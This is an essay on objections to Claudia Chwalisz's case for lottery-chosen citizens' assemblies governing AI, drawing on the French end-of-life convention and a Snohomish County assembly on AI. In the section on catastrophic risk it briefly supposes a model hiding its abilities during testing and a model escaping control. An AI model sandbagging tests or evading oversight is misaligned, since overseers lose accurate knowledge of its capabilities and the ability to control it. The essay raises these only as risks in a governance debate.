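# Objections to Claudia Chwalisz's case for citizens' assemblies on AI, and the replies

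## What Chwalisz proposes and how an assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to reflect a population, who study an issue, deliberate on it and make recommendations. Claudia Chwalisz, founder of the non-profit DemocracyNext, argues that such groups should help decide how companies and governments develop and use AI. British Columbia, in Canada, held the first modern assembly in 2004, according to DemocracyNext's *Impact Report 2025*. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) count more than 1,000 worldwide, including similar bodies such as citizens' juries. Climate, infrastructure and urban planning are common topics. In Ireland, assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion recommended the referendums that changed the constitution.

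Chwalisz came to the subject through research on populism, which she began in about 2012. She concluded that people turn to populist parties partly because they feel they have no say in decisions that affect them, and that better economic or immigration policy would not give them that say. From 2018 to 2022 she led the work on citizen participation at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, and built a database of several hundred assemblies there.

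Chwalisz's case for choosing members by lottery rather than election is mainly about incentives. She told Jenny Stefanotti, host of the Denizen podcast, in October 2024 that assembly members cannot stand for re-election, so they have no campaign to pay for and no electoral cycle to worry about, and lobbyists lose the influence that campaign money gives them. This argument does not depend on lottery-chosen people being wiser than politicians. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual for organisers, makes the bolder claim that many diverse people reach better decisions than a more uniform group. That claim matters more when the subject is as technical as AI.

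### The stages of an assembly

Every assembly has a convener, the government, company or other body that commissions it and sets its question. Chwalisz says the convener of a one-off assembly almost always chooses the question, though members quite often challenge how it is framed. Permanent assemblies have a lasting legal basis and rotating members, and some let citizens pick the topics, as in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium.

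Organisers then choose the members by lottery (sortition), in two rounds. First, a president, prime minister or mayor sends letters to people picked at random, often about 30,000. The letter states the issue, the meeting dates, the pay and what will happen to the recommendations. Some groups accept more readily than others, so the organisers hold a second draw among those who said yes, adjusted so that the final group roughly matches the population on gender, age, region and socioeconomic background. Local assemblies usually have 35 to 65 members, and national ones have about 100, sometimes as many as 150.

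The second draw can only correct for traits that the organisers record. If people who already trust public institutions are more likely to accept the invitation, an assembly could match the census on age and region and still differ from the country in outlook. Paying members and covering their travel and childcare should reduce this problem, but probably won't remove it. Stefanotti raised a related worry, that members may match the public demographically without sharing its values. Chwalisz answered that organisers can record small-group conversations in the wider community, use software to identify the main themes, and give the results to the assembly as part of its evidence.

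Members first spend time getting to know one another, then identify the values they share on the issue. Chwalisz cites research, without naming it, that links members' later ability to handle complexity more closely to this early group-building than to anything else.

Learning takes up the largest share of the time. Members hear from academics, civil society groups, people with direct experience of the problem and, where relevant, philosophers or religious leaders. A committee of around ten people with different perspectives on the issue usually selects the speakers and the reading. Members can ask for more, and sessions are held a few weeks apart partly so that the organisers have time to find the extra experts.

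Deliberation means weighing evidence and reasons together to reach a shared judgement. Members do this in small groups and in full session, alternating between hearing evidence and drafting recommendations. Near the end they vote, and a recommendation usually needs the support of at least 75% of members. If a draft falls just short, the group can ask what amendment would win enough votes.

Voting rules vary, but members often rate each recommendation from one to five, where three means roughly "I can live with this" and counts towards the threshold. A recommendation that passes with 75% is therefore acceptable to three-quarters of the members, but the share who positively want it may be much smaller. Anyone who presents the result as the informed will of the public should distinguish acceptance from support.

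After the vote the public authority is supposed to answer every recommendation, either with a yes and a timetable or with a no and its reasons. In most places that is all it owes, because the recommendations are advice. (The permanent assembly in Paris goes further and drafts bills for the city council to vote on.)

A local assembly usually deliberates for five to ten days and a national one for longer, spread over several months. Chwalisz ranks time as the most important design criterion after the lottery, and says a group with only five days could produce little more than high-level priorities. She and her colleagues concede in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that assemblies are resource-intensive, slow and hard to scale.

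### The French convention on the end of life

Chwalisz uses France's citizens' convention on the end of life as her example of what a long assembly can do. In September 2022 Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, asked the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), a consultative body that represents organised civil society, to run it. Borne asked whether the existing framework for supporting people at the end of life suited the different situations they face or needed changes. Claire Thoury, who chaired the convention's governance committee, told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that 185 citizens came together after the lottery and 184 stayed to the end, a remarkably low dropout over nine weekends of work. The group was larger than the national range Chwalisz gives.

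Chwalisz writes that the members met for 27 days over four months, heard more than 60 experts and made 67 recommendations in a 176-page report. CESE (2023), published when the convention closed in April of that year, also gives 27 days, divided into nine sessions. CESE's *Fin de vie* (2026) confirms the 67 proposals and the more than 60 speakers. The speakers included patients and religious representatives as well as doctors, philosophers and lawyers, so they were "experts" only in the broad sense in which Chwalisz uses the word.

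The members adopted their report with 92% support. On the hardest point, whether France should allow active assistance in dying, 75.6% of those voting were in favour, just over the customary threshold. Chwalisz recalls one member who opposed euthanasia on religious grounds at the start and still opposed it personally at the end. The member said on French television that she voted for the change anyway, because the others had listened to her without judgment and she had come to understand their view. Chwalisz counts the story in the method's favour, and it suggests that people who lose an argument can accept the outcome. It also suggests that the 75.6% may overstate how many members thought the change was right.

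The official response took much longer than the deliberation. President Emmanuel Macron received the members in April 2023 and said he wanted their recommendations to form the basis of legislation by the end of that summer. Parliament did not give final approval to a law on assisted dying until July 2026. CESE describes the law as the culmination of a democratic process that began with the convention and an opinion from the national ethics committee. CESE organised the convention, so it is a good source for the number of days and votes but a less neutral one for how much the convention influenced the law. Thoury, now CESE's president, says such conventions do not replace parliament.

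### What she asks for on AI

Chwalisz sees AI as the same kind of issue, one with a technical side that rests on choices about values. On its AI governance page, DemocracyNext argues that technology company owners and workers, experts and politicians cannot answer these questions alone. Experts still have a place in the learning phase of any assembly. DemocracyNext also argues that a broadly representative group of everyday people, chosen by lottery and given the conditions to deliberate, can and should shape how AI is developed and deployed and how it affects society.

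She set out her reasons most fully in November 2025, in a speech at the conference of FARI, a Brussels institute concerned with AI for the common good. The speech, as summarised in DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, gave three of them:

- AI has consequences for public values such as rights, justice and dignity. Whether a school should use facial recognition, or a police force should use software to predict crime, is in her view a democratic question and not an engineering one.
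- AI has spread faster than any earlier technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and if public debate starts years after a system is in use, the norms have already formed by default.
- A handful of private firms hold most of the expertise. The people who build the systems also have the knowledge that oversight requires, so the firms end up writing the terms of their own regulation.

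Only the point about values leads directly to citizens' assemblies. The points about speed and about firms knowing more than the government show that present oversight is weak, but a government could respond to both by hiring engineers for its regulator. They do not show that a body chosen by lottery would do better. To justify assemblies, Chwalisz also needs the premise that the open questions are mostly about what people want from the technology, and much of the disagreement with her position is about that premise.

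### How far the proposal goes

Chwalisz set out her ideas most concretely in a short paper with Stefaan Verhulst, a data governance researcher at New York University, ahead of the Paris AI summit of February 2025. *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2025) favours AI localism, their term for governing AI through cities and regions close to where people use the systems. They want local and regional assemblies to take up questions such as which rules should apply to AI in healthcare, or how students and teachers may use generative AI. For the European Union, they suggest either a series of national assemblies on a common question or EU-wide assemblies on new issues in governing emerging technologies. They also call for programmes to train local people in AI literacy and governance, and for local models of data governance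 that remain compatible with global standards.

In the FARI speech, Chwalisz developed the data idea, drawing on Verhulst's work. AI companies have collected Wikipedia, academic archives and government portals in bulk to train their models, and some institutions have responded by putting their material behind paywalls. Chwalisz wants a shared pool of data with governed access, benefits for contributors, community oversight, and technical ways to trace where data came from. In the speech she also welcomed the experiments with public input at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as building blocks, but doubted that a lab can commission its own democratic oversight.

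These proposals are principles and a handful of local and European ideas, and they fall well short of a design for regulating frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Neither the paper nor the summary of the speech specifies which body would convene an assembly on frontier models, what the assembly could require a lab to do, or who would enforce its decision. Her general principles suggest that she would want a public convener, a lasting legal basis and a duty to respond, but she has not said so for frontier AI.

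Two of Chwalisz's allies, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, go further. Their *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of labs and national governments, on how fast frontier AI should advance. Tang sits on DemocracyNext's advisory council, but the proposal is Landemore and Tang's own. In 2025 Chwalisz and Verhulst were doubtful about a global assembly on AI because no public authority at that level can enforce anything. DemocracyNext may have become more open to the idea since then. Its newsletter of 2 October 2026 suggests that the EU could legally enforce the Global Citizens' Assembly on AI.

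DemocracyNext still stated on its AI governance page in May 2026 that it had no active project on these questions, and this appears to remain true. In October 2026 the practical programmes on its website covered cities and regions, cultural institutions, the economy and the natural world, with AI listed under research. The plans in its *Impact Report 2025* do not include a project on governing AI either. Most of its recent AI work is about using AI inside assemblies for tasks such as translation and transcription. So for now Chwalisz makes the case for citizens governing AI in speeches and papers, and the evidence for it has to come mostly from assemblies on other subjects and from other organisations' experiments.

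Critics question the expertise, speed and scale of citizens' assemblies, and the control that conveners have over them. Most of these critics are addressing assemblies in general rather than Chwalisz herself. Technocrats and some AI-risk researchers raise further doubts.

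## The case for leaving AI decisions to experts, and the reply

Members of an assembly usually know little about its subject when they arrive. They can at least draw on their own experience when the subject is marriage or the end of life, but a member who hears two computer scientists disagree about what an AI model can do has little basis for choosing between them. If she chooses wrongly, her mistake may harm many other people. Critics with this worry want people who can judge the evidence to decide, but they disagree about who those people are.

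### Industry, officials or the public

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wanted to leave AI decisions to the industry. In May 2023 he told NBC's *Meet the Press* that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible", according to Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023). He wanted the main companies to agree among themselves not to race to the bottom, because he expected early government rules to be too restrictive. Futurism quotes him as adding that no one in government "could get it right". Schmidt was talking about regulators and did not mention assemblies, but if professional regulators cannot understand the technology, a few dozen residents given a reading pack would seem even less likely to.

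A company can understand its product better than anyone and still be a poor judge of how much risk other people should bear. Schmidt has recognised part of this problem. MIT Sloan reports that he suggested having a group of 10 to 20 people draw up a list of possible AI rules, but then doubted that chief executives "driven by revenue" would agree to anything. His more recent writing also makes him hard to cite as a defender of technocracy. According to DemocracyNext's one-line summary of a *New York Times* article, he and Andrew Sorota warn that unchecked AI in government and politics could speed up authoritarian control. Sorota has since joined Landemore and Tang in calling for a global citizens' assembly.

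Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes a more careful case for leaving decisions about AI to public officials. He opposes involving more people in more of these decisions for five reasons. He thinks the call for participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, and that participation duplicates existing structures of government. He also argues that it takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices, and that it is "morally myopic", meaning that the public overlooks things and creates moral problems of its own. Finally, he considers it the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate its supporters. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

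Himmelreich was writing about public participation in general, and his alternative is still democratic, which makes him harder to answer than Schmidt. Chwalisz can tell Schmidt that firms should not write their own rules, and Himmelreich would presumably agree. To answer Himmelreich, she has to show that a body chosen by lottery adds something that a well-run, accountable ministry would lack. Her best argument is about incentives, since assembly members have no election to win. But that argument works better against elected politicians than against civil servants, who do not stand for election either.

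### Catastrophic risk

People who worry about AI catastrophe have a different set of reasons for caution, and these would hold even if every company were honest. Whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or would hide its abilities during a test, is a question with a right answer, and a 75% vote does nothing to change it. The stakes also differ from those of most policy. A city can undo a bad planning decision, but a society may get no second attempt after a catastrophe, so a procedure that works well nine times out of ten might not be good enough. (This counts against overconfident experts as well. It favours whichever body makes the fewest serious errors, and somebody would have to show which one that is.)

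Some information is also too dangerous to share. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that giving an assembly the details it would need to diagnose a technical incident could create a hazard. An expert who explains exactly how a model helped with a pathogen also reveals part of how to make one. Organisers could vet the members and swear them to secrecy, but every person they exclude makes the assembly less representative of the population, and the lottery is there to make it representative. Chwalisz does not seem to have addressed this problem.

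None of this has to mean shutting the public out, and Xiyue, for one, favours assemblies in a limited role. Landemore thinks that much of the writing on AI's dangers does shut the public out. In August 2026 Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, complained about three texts:

- *AI 2027*, an essay of April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how a race to superintelligence might unfold, with a real chance that humans lose control. Landemore says it treats the public as a population that elites protect.
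- *Europe 2031*, published in June 2026, warns that Europe could become irrelevant in AI within a few years. In her reading the public is at best an audience to mobilise behind a plan made in Brussels and in boardrooms.
- "We Must Act Now" is a four-sentence statement of July 2026, signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates. It calls on "economists, policymakers and technology leaders" to act, and society appears only as a beneficiary.

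Her complaint fits the statement best, since the sentence she quotes lists who must act and omits the public. But "policymakers" includes people whom the public elects, and Himmelreich would say that this is how the public takes part. The complaint is weaker against the two essays, because predicting who will make the decisions is different from recommending that they should. Landemore also reports that Michiel Bakker, a co-author of *Europe 2031*, first raised the idea of a global constitution for AI that most people in the world could accept, so at least one author of these texts is open to public input.

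Landemore also claims that giving more people a say is the remedy for both losing control of AI and losing sovereignty. That seems hasty. Public pressure might help by slowing a reckless race, but if a model escapes control because nobody knew how to test it properly, a larger electorate would not have supplied that knowledge.

### The reply from facts and values

Chwalisz does not claim that citizens chosen by lottery can do the experts' work. She opened her FARI speech by citing the physicist Richard Feynman, who said in 1955, with the atomic bomb in mind, that scientific knowledge gives people the power to do good or bad but no instructions for using it. DemocracyNext describes her conclusion as a division of labour in which experts say what is possible and public deliberation establishes what is desirable. In the Denizen podcast episode *#61 Deliberative Democracy and AI*, she described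 people deciding together: "the science tells us this, but do we want that to happen".

In the first interview, she told Stefanotti that technocracy is the flip side of populism and that the two reinforce each other. If experts settle questions that are really about values, people who dislike the answer have nobody to argue with, and some will turn to a party that despises experts.

The reply works well for many uses of AI. An engineer can measure how often facial recognition misidentifies a child, but that does not settle whether schools should use it to watch children. However, Chwalisz's premise that none of these issues is purely technical is too weak to support the conclusion she needs, because a question can involve some value judgments and still depend almost entirely on a fact that nobody in the assembly can check.

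An assembly might decide that society should accept at most a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe from a new model (the figures here are invented). This looks like the kind of value judgement that Chwalisz wants the public to make. Somebody must then decide whether a particular model is within the limit. If one team of researchers puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at one in 50, the model is within the limit on the first estimate and over it on the second. Whoever chooses between the estimates therefore decides whether the model is allowed, and the assembly's limit has very little effect on the outcome.

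The members could also say what should happen when experts disagree. They might require the lab to convince most independent specialists that the risk is below the limit, or let a release go ahead unless someone shows that the risk is above it. This choice is also about values, because it depends on whether people mind a needless delay more than a missed danger. The public would therefore have a larger role in the decision than a technocrat would expect. To choose sensibly, though, the members would need to know roughly how reliable the specialists' methods are, and they would have to rely on specialists to tell them.

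The limit also depends on what people get in return. Someone might accept a 1-in-10,000 risk for a cure for cancer but refuse it for a better office assistant, and the benefits of an unreleased model are also forecasts. So the values can't be fully separated from the facts here. Chwalisz does not appear to have worked through a case like this in public. Her division still helps, because it requires experts to show where their evidence stops and their own attitude to risk begins, but it doesn't settle what to do when the evidence is in dispute.

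### Four tasks, and which of them suit an assembly

Xiyue makes the division more practical by asking what job an assembly would be doing, and separates four.

Setting values means deciding what a society wants from AI and how much risk it will accept to get it. Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally well suited to this work, which needs slow, reflective judgement and rarely requires anyone to diagnose a fault. For example, the French climate convention turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while weighing who should carry the burden. But its members started from a target. An AI assembly would have no agreed figure for tolerable risk, so its members would first have to deal with disputed probabilities.

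Citizens' assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. That work requires speed and narrow specialist knowledge, and it may involve the dangerous information that Xiyue warns about.

Emergency responses are harder to assign to either experts or an assembly. Officials may have only hours to act, and an assembly needs several weekends. But people also want emergency powers to stay within limits they have accepted. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set those limits in advance and that officials act quickly within them. For instance, an assembly might decide under what conditions a government may order a lab to switch off a model, and for how long.

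Xiyue considers the other natural job for an assembly to be reviewing institutions afterwards, to judge whether they acted legitimately. Members would compare what officials did with the norms that an earlier assembly had set. This is probably right for most cases, but secrecy is again a problem in the hardest ones, because members can't fairly judge a decision without knowing what the officials knew when they made it.

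Under this plan, citizens would work before and after a crisis, while experts and officials would handle the crisis itself. Chwalisz has not proposed this division, but it fits her principle. It also accommodates most of what Schmidt could reasonably say about technical knowledge. It does not answer Himmelreich's objection that elected bodies can already set values and review institutions.

### The assembly in Snohomish County

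Snohomish County, north of Seattle in Washington State, has more than 870,000 people. In May and June 2026 it held an assembly on how the county government should use AI. Two local broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, had found city officials in the area using ChatGPT to answer constituents and draft policy. Civic Genius, a non-profit, ran the assembly with money from five foundations.

New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts the assembly's size at 40 residents, while local reporters put it at 29. Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* attributes the difference to dropouts. The organisers sent 15,000 letters and recruited 40 people, of whom 32 came on the first day and 29 helped make the final recommendations. Participants each received $500 for about 40 hours. Most of those who dropped out did so before the work started, and more than a quarter of the carefully balanced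 sample was missing at the vote.

The members heard from law and technology academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. They then studied the tools the county already used, including licence-plate cameras and a system called Cora that suggests questions to emergency call operators. A recommendation needed 80% support to pass. Sanford (2026) reported in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies* that 35 of more than 50 passed.

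Only one proposal was unanimous, according to Greene Barrett. It said the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem. Seven others got over 95%. One of these would require an employee to check any algorithmic result that harms a resident and offer an appeal. Another would require the county to tell residents at once when they are dealing with an AI system. The members also wanted humans to make all final decisions, and they wanted legal recourse for people whose data leaks. A proposal that AI should assist employees without replacing whole departments failed with 79%, one vote short if all 29 members voted.

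These proposals are sensible, and a county lawyer could work with most of them. They are also fairly general, and a critic could say that a competent official would have written much the same list in a week. A disagreement among the members is better evidence of their competence. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes one group proposing that the county drop any system that an audit finds wrong more than 15% of the time, while others wanted a limit nearer 5%. The members were right to ask how much error the county should accept, but to answer well they would need to know how often county employees make the same mistakes, and whether the errors affect a spelling check or an emergency call.

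They seem to have noticed the difficulty. They recommended a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. KNKX quotes one member, Mhindra Lukka, saying that the board should classify each system by risk and work out how to audit it. So the assembly decided the principles itself and left the measurements to a body that includes experts, which is close to what we would expect from Chwalisz's reply.

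Some of the people who praised the members' grasp of the subject had a stake in the result. Al Hleileh, who spoke to the assembly, runs Civic Marketplace, the company that sponsored Greene Barrett's article. He said in the article that members asked more searching questions than he usually hears in government technology circles, such as what happens to their data when someone buys the vendor. Jared Mead, a county councilmember who co-sponsored the resolution backing the assembly, said the members probably knew more about AI than the councillors who would vote on their proposals. He also told Sanford that most elected officials, including himself, know little about how government uses AI.

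The county had bought its AI tools through the normal channels of elected government, yet Mead's admission shows that at least one elected member did not know much about them. Existing structures were therefore providing less oversight than Himmelreich's objection assumes. Himmelreich could reply that the council should have demanded a list of the tools, which would have cost less than an assembly. Washington's legislature also took an expert route by setting up a state AI task force, which made eleven policy recommendations over two years, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. However, the task force dealt with the state, and the county still had to write its own rules.

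It is hard to say how much the members learned. Two of them told reporters that their views had shifted. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county using AI and came to see its value for translation, while Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who arrived keen on efficiency, gave more thought to social effects. Nobody seems to have published a test of what members knew before and after. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* announced that FIDE North America would evaluate the process, but FIDE was also advising on its design, and its evaluation does not appear to be out yet. The county executive also kept the county's own staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members thought this was a mistake, and on the question of competence they were probably right, since the staff knew how the tools worked in practice.

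Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council recognised the assembly's work in July 2026. Recognising the work is not the same as adopting it, and Mead had already said that the council probably could not adopt everything.

In November 2025 an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland considered what role AI should play in society, a broader question than the one in Snohomish. Its members settled on five major issues, with two objectives and a set of proposals for each, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. This is further evidence that ordinary people can organise a large and unfamiliar subject, though neither assembly had to judge whether a particular frontier model was safe.

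### How far the division goes

A county's assembly on AI has advantages that an assembly on frontier safety would lack. Residents know what it is like to call an emergency line or wait for an answer from an office. Auditors can count a tool's errors, and the county can cancel the contract. Many of the Snohomish recommendations rely on these conditions. Appeals, audits and legal recourse help after something has gone wrong, and they protect very well against mistakes that people survive and can correct. But preventing a catastrophe requires recognising the danger beforehand, often from indirect evidence about abilities that a model has not yet shown outside a laboratory.

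Some of the competence should carry over to AI. People who ask who is accountable for a permit decision can ask the same about a model's release, and they may press a lab's witnesses harder than a specialist who hopes to work there would. But there is no evidence from Snohomish that they could tell which of two conflicting risk estimates to believe.

The disagreement between Chwalisz and her critics therefore depends on how much of AI governance can be split into facts for experts and values for the public. One test is whether two people with the same values would still disagree. They mostly wouldn't disagree about cameras in schools once they had seen the error rates, so the remaining argument is about values, and an assembly is a good place to have it. They might disagree completely about releasing a powerful model, because one expects a useful product and the other expects a disaster.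 While the experts argue, an assembly could still decide how cautious to be and who has to prove what. That decision would settle more if the experts' estimates were closer together.

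## Speed and global reach

A good rule about caution is of little use if it comes too late. Chwalisz said on the Denizen podcast that setting up an assembly often takes at least four or five months, if not six. A long national assembly then meets for about four months, as the French convention did. A government starting from scratch should therefore allow eight to ten months.

Frontier AI can change a great deal in that time. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People could solve all of them, and the best models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If a government had commissioned an assembly on the day the test came out and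 spent four months preparing it, the members would have started in July and voted in November. Experts writing the members' reading material in the spring would have described models as almost helpless with new kinds of puzzle, which would have been badly wrong by the time of the vote.

One test is a narrow measure, and parliaments are even slower than citizens' assemblies, as France's law on assisted dying shows. But an advisory assembly adds months to the time the legislature already takes, so the objection supports leaving action to regulators who can use their existing powers.

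### Which findings would last

Recommendations based on what models cannot do go out of date fastest. The error limits the Snohomish members argued over, 5% or 15%, would not last long either, because a limit that is hard for today's tools to meet may be easy for next year's. But a resident's right to know that she is dealing with an AI system, and to appeal to a person, does not depend on how good the system is.

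The effect of some recommendations changes as AI improves, even if their wording stays the same. AI tools will become "the best solution" to more of Snohomish County's problems, so the members' unanimous rule will allow far more AI in a few years than they had in mind. Keeping all final decisions with humans does little harm while people are more accurate than the software, but the members might have voted differently if they had expected the software to become more accurate.

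Assembly members can keep their recommendations from becoming outdated by making them conditional, for instance by tying a safeguard to the result of an independent test. They can also set limits on emergency action in advance, as Xiyue proposes. A permanent assembly could revisit old recommendations without repeating most of the set-up. Chwalisz favours permanent assemblies, but mainly because one-off assemblies depend on political will. She does not appear to have offered them as an answer to the objection about speed.

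### Slowing down "just enough"

DemocracyNext suggests on its AI governance page that deliberation may "slow things down just enough" for decisions to gain legitimacy and take account of safety. This works when the people who commission the assembly also control when the technology arrives. A county can wait to sign a contract until its assembly reports, and residents lose only a few months of any benefit from the tool. But a lab has no reason to hold back a model while an advisory assembly meets. The assembly then delays the decision but not the technology, and norms form by default, the outcome Chwalisz warned about in her FARI speech.

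According to DemocracyNext's summary, she also said in that speech that AI governance "isn't about slowing down innovation". The two statements are consistent if the "things" to slow down are decisions. If she also wants labs to wait, she needs a law requiring it, and she has not proposed one.

She also replies that local bodies can test a policy, change it and adapt quickly. This is plausible for a lot of software. A school district, for example, can try a tutoring program in two schools for a term and then drop it. The summary reports more than 150 examples of AI localism, but these include cities' assessments of their own algorithms. The examples show that local governments are active, but they are little evidence of how quickly a local assembly can work.

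### Letting AI do some of the work

Automation is the obvious remedy for the slowness that Chwalisz and colleagues admit in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, but they warn that too much of it could remove much of what makes assemblies worth holding. In their view, assemblies don't only produce recommendations. They also give members practice in reasoning, listening and reaching a shared judgement, skills that weaken without use. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* borrows a test for tools from David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, which is to take the tool away and see whether people can still do the task. Someone who learned arithmetic on an abacus usually can, while someone who has always used a calculator may not be able to.

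They think that automating transcription, translation and scheduling costs members almost nothing. A first summary by a model costs them some practice, which may be worth it if they then revise the summary themselves. But if a model works out what the group thinks, or runs the discussion, it removes the activity that made the event a deliberation. Their example of good use is an assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, where 40 members deliberated in seven languages. Software from the company Dembrane gave each member a daily summary in their own language, after facilitators had checked it. (A co-founder of Dembrane is one of the paper's authors.)

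The authors admit that few of these tools have been put through Krakauer's test, so many of the verdicts are deductions. They also leave open what to do about a tool that produces a better recommendation than the members could have reached alone. That case matters for frontier AI because, if a government needed a judgement on a dangerous model within weeks, worse practice in citizenship might be acceptable.

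Organisers could more safely save time on the preparation before members meet. Chwalisz says much of this work is repetitive, and DemocracyNext has planned an AI assistant to help draft invitation letters and procurement documents. If such a tool cut six months of preparation to three, a ten-month process would take seven, which would help a city but would still be slow for frontier AI.

### Landemore's three tiers

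Landemore would also prefer to meet in person, in as many countries as possible, but doubts that there is time. Her plan of August 2026 begins with the fastest method and lets slower ones correct it:

- Within months, AI models would ask people around the world what they want from the technology and what it should never do. The models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI, with regional versions where views differ.
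- Participants would then deliberate with one another online, in real time and with AI facilitators, and revise the draft.
- Countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The opening consultation looks feasible. Landemore points out that in 2025 Anthropic used AI to interview nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. She wants to run the consultation on the labs' own platforms, which creates a separate problem of control.

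She accepts that a draft based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, but argues that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That correction took more than a century in many countries, which is not very reassuring. The models could also distort the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* of 25 frontier models, whose outputs often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey.

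The consultation that opens Chwalisz's proposal would not be deliberation by her own standard. In *Politics Without Politicians*, a 2026 DemocracyNext interview, she said that millions of people reacting to statements on a platform are aggregating opinions. In her consultation, people would respond to an AI model and never hear from one another.

Chwalisz does not seem to have responded to the plan, but it conflicts with what she has said about meeting online. She told Denizen that she is most interested in in-person assemblies and knows of no "magic shortcut" to trust. She said that in many online processes, between a fifth and a third of the people selected had no computer they could use for every session. She thinks an online assembly costs more than an in-person one once organisers provide equipment, training and pay. She would probably treat Landemore's consultation as evidence for an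 assembly to consider, and doubt that the online stage could replace an assembly. The final stage is closest to Chwalisz's methods. Landemore has become more optimistic about assemblies on Zoom, partly because of one in Michigan during the pandemic.

Taiwan tried something in between in 2024, when, Tang recalls, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online adverts made with generative AI. It then chose 447 people who were representative of the population and put them in groups of ten. AI only facilitated the discussions, and a member had to persuade the other nine before an idea went further. So AI can help run a large deliberation without replacing persuasion between people, at least on a concrete national problem.

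### A few people speaking for everyone

A faster assembly would still include only a few people. The political theorists Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati argue in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024) that a lottery gives a few people power over everyone else, who neither authorised them nor took part in their reasoning. They mainly oppose replacing elections with lotteries, which goes well beyond an advisory assembly on AI. But part of their argument applies to any assembly. Members are supposed to learn and change their minds, and as they do, they think less like the people they were chosen to resemble.

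According to Landemore in the interview with Chwalisz, the president of France's National Assembly made the complaint more bluntly, telling the members of the end-of-life convention that they had "no legitimacy to decide".

Some evidence suggests that members do not drift far from public opinion. Landemore said that polls found majority support for 13 of the 14 main proposals from France's climate convention; the exception was a lower motorway speed limit. The results of the Irish referendums on abortion and same-sex marriage also matched the assemblies' views fairly closely. These results are encouraging about the content of the recommendations, but they do not show that the members had a right to decide. Views on frontier AI may also shift more during an assembly, because fewer people start with a settled opinion.

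Chwalisz grants part of the objection. McKinney and Chwalisz (2025), in *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation*, acknowledge that involving a tiny fraction of the population raises doubts about legitimacy. They separate five things that people mean by scaling:

- scaling out, which puts more people into one process, directly or by collecting their views for the members
- scaling up, to international or global decisions
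- scaling across, to more places, issues and institutions
- scaling deep, which gives assemblies more influence, often by making them permanent
- scaling in, which improves the quality of the deliberation.

McKinney and Chwalisz worry most about using AI to include more people in a deliberation, because trust is harder to build in a larger group. Chwalisz considers 30 to 50 people about the best size for a high-quality deliberation, and she hopes for many more assemblies, some of them permanent.

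Including a large share of a population would take many assemblies. In a country of 10 million, one assembly of 100 new members a year would include 5,000 people in 50 years, or one in 2,000. A thousand local assemblies a year, with 50 members each, would reach 2.5 million people over the same period, a quarter of the population if nobody served twice. But the country would have to hold about as many assemblies every year as Chwalisz and her colleagues have counted worldwide so far. Scaling across could eventually answer much of the complaint about exclusion, but not soon enough for decisions about the next few generations of AI.

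In an unadjusted lottery for 100 seats in a global assembly, drawn from 8 billion people, a country of 10 million can expect an eighth of a seat. Its chance of getting at least one seat is 1 − (1 − 0.00125)^100, or about 12%, rising to about 71% with 1,000 seats. Organisers can balance the draw by region, but 100 seats are too few to give every country one. Tang concedes that even with 10,000 members most people would receive no invitation, and wants local meetings at every level to feed into the assembly.

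### Localism or a global assembly

Chwalisz and Verhulst had a different reason for doubting a global assembly. In the newsletter that launched their localism paper, Verhulst and Chwalisz, in *AI Localism*, offered their approach as "an alternative vision" to one. (The paper's web page says it first appeared in January 2024, but the text looks ahead to the Paris summit of February 2025, and DemocracyNext's own listing gives 22 January 2025. The 2024 date is almost certainly a slip.)

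Verhulst and Chwalisz's best evidence for localism was an earlier global assembly on climate. Its declaration consisted of seven broad, one-sentence statements, and they found it hard to point to any concrete effect. They argued that local people know how a hospital or school works, trust a process they can see, and can give or withhold informal consent to a new system. They also said that localism did not mean rejecting global governance, and that they wanted several layers of governance.

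A local body cannot bind a global firm. A county can refuse to buy a model or insist on terms in the contract, but it has no say over how a lab trains the next one. Local and global deliberation can work together, and the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign active in 2026, wants both to feed into international AI governance. But someone with authority at that level still has to act on the assemblies' recommendations.

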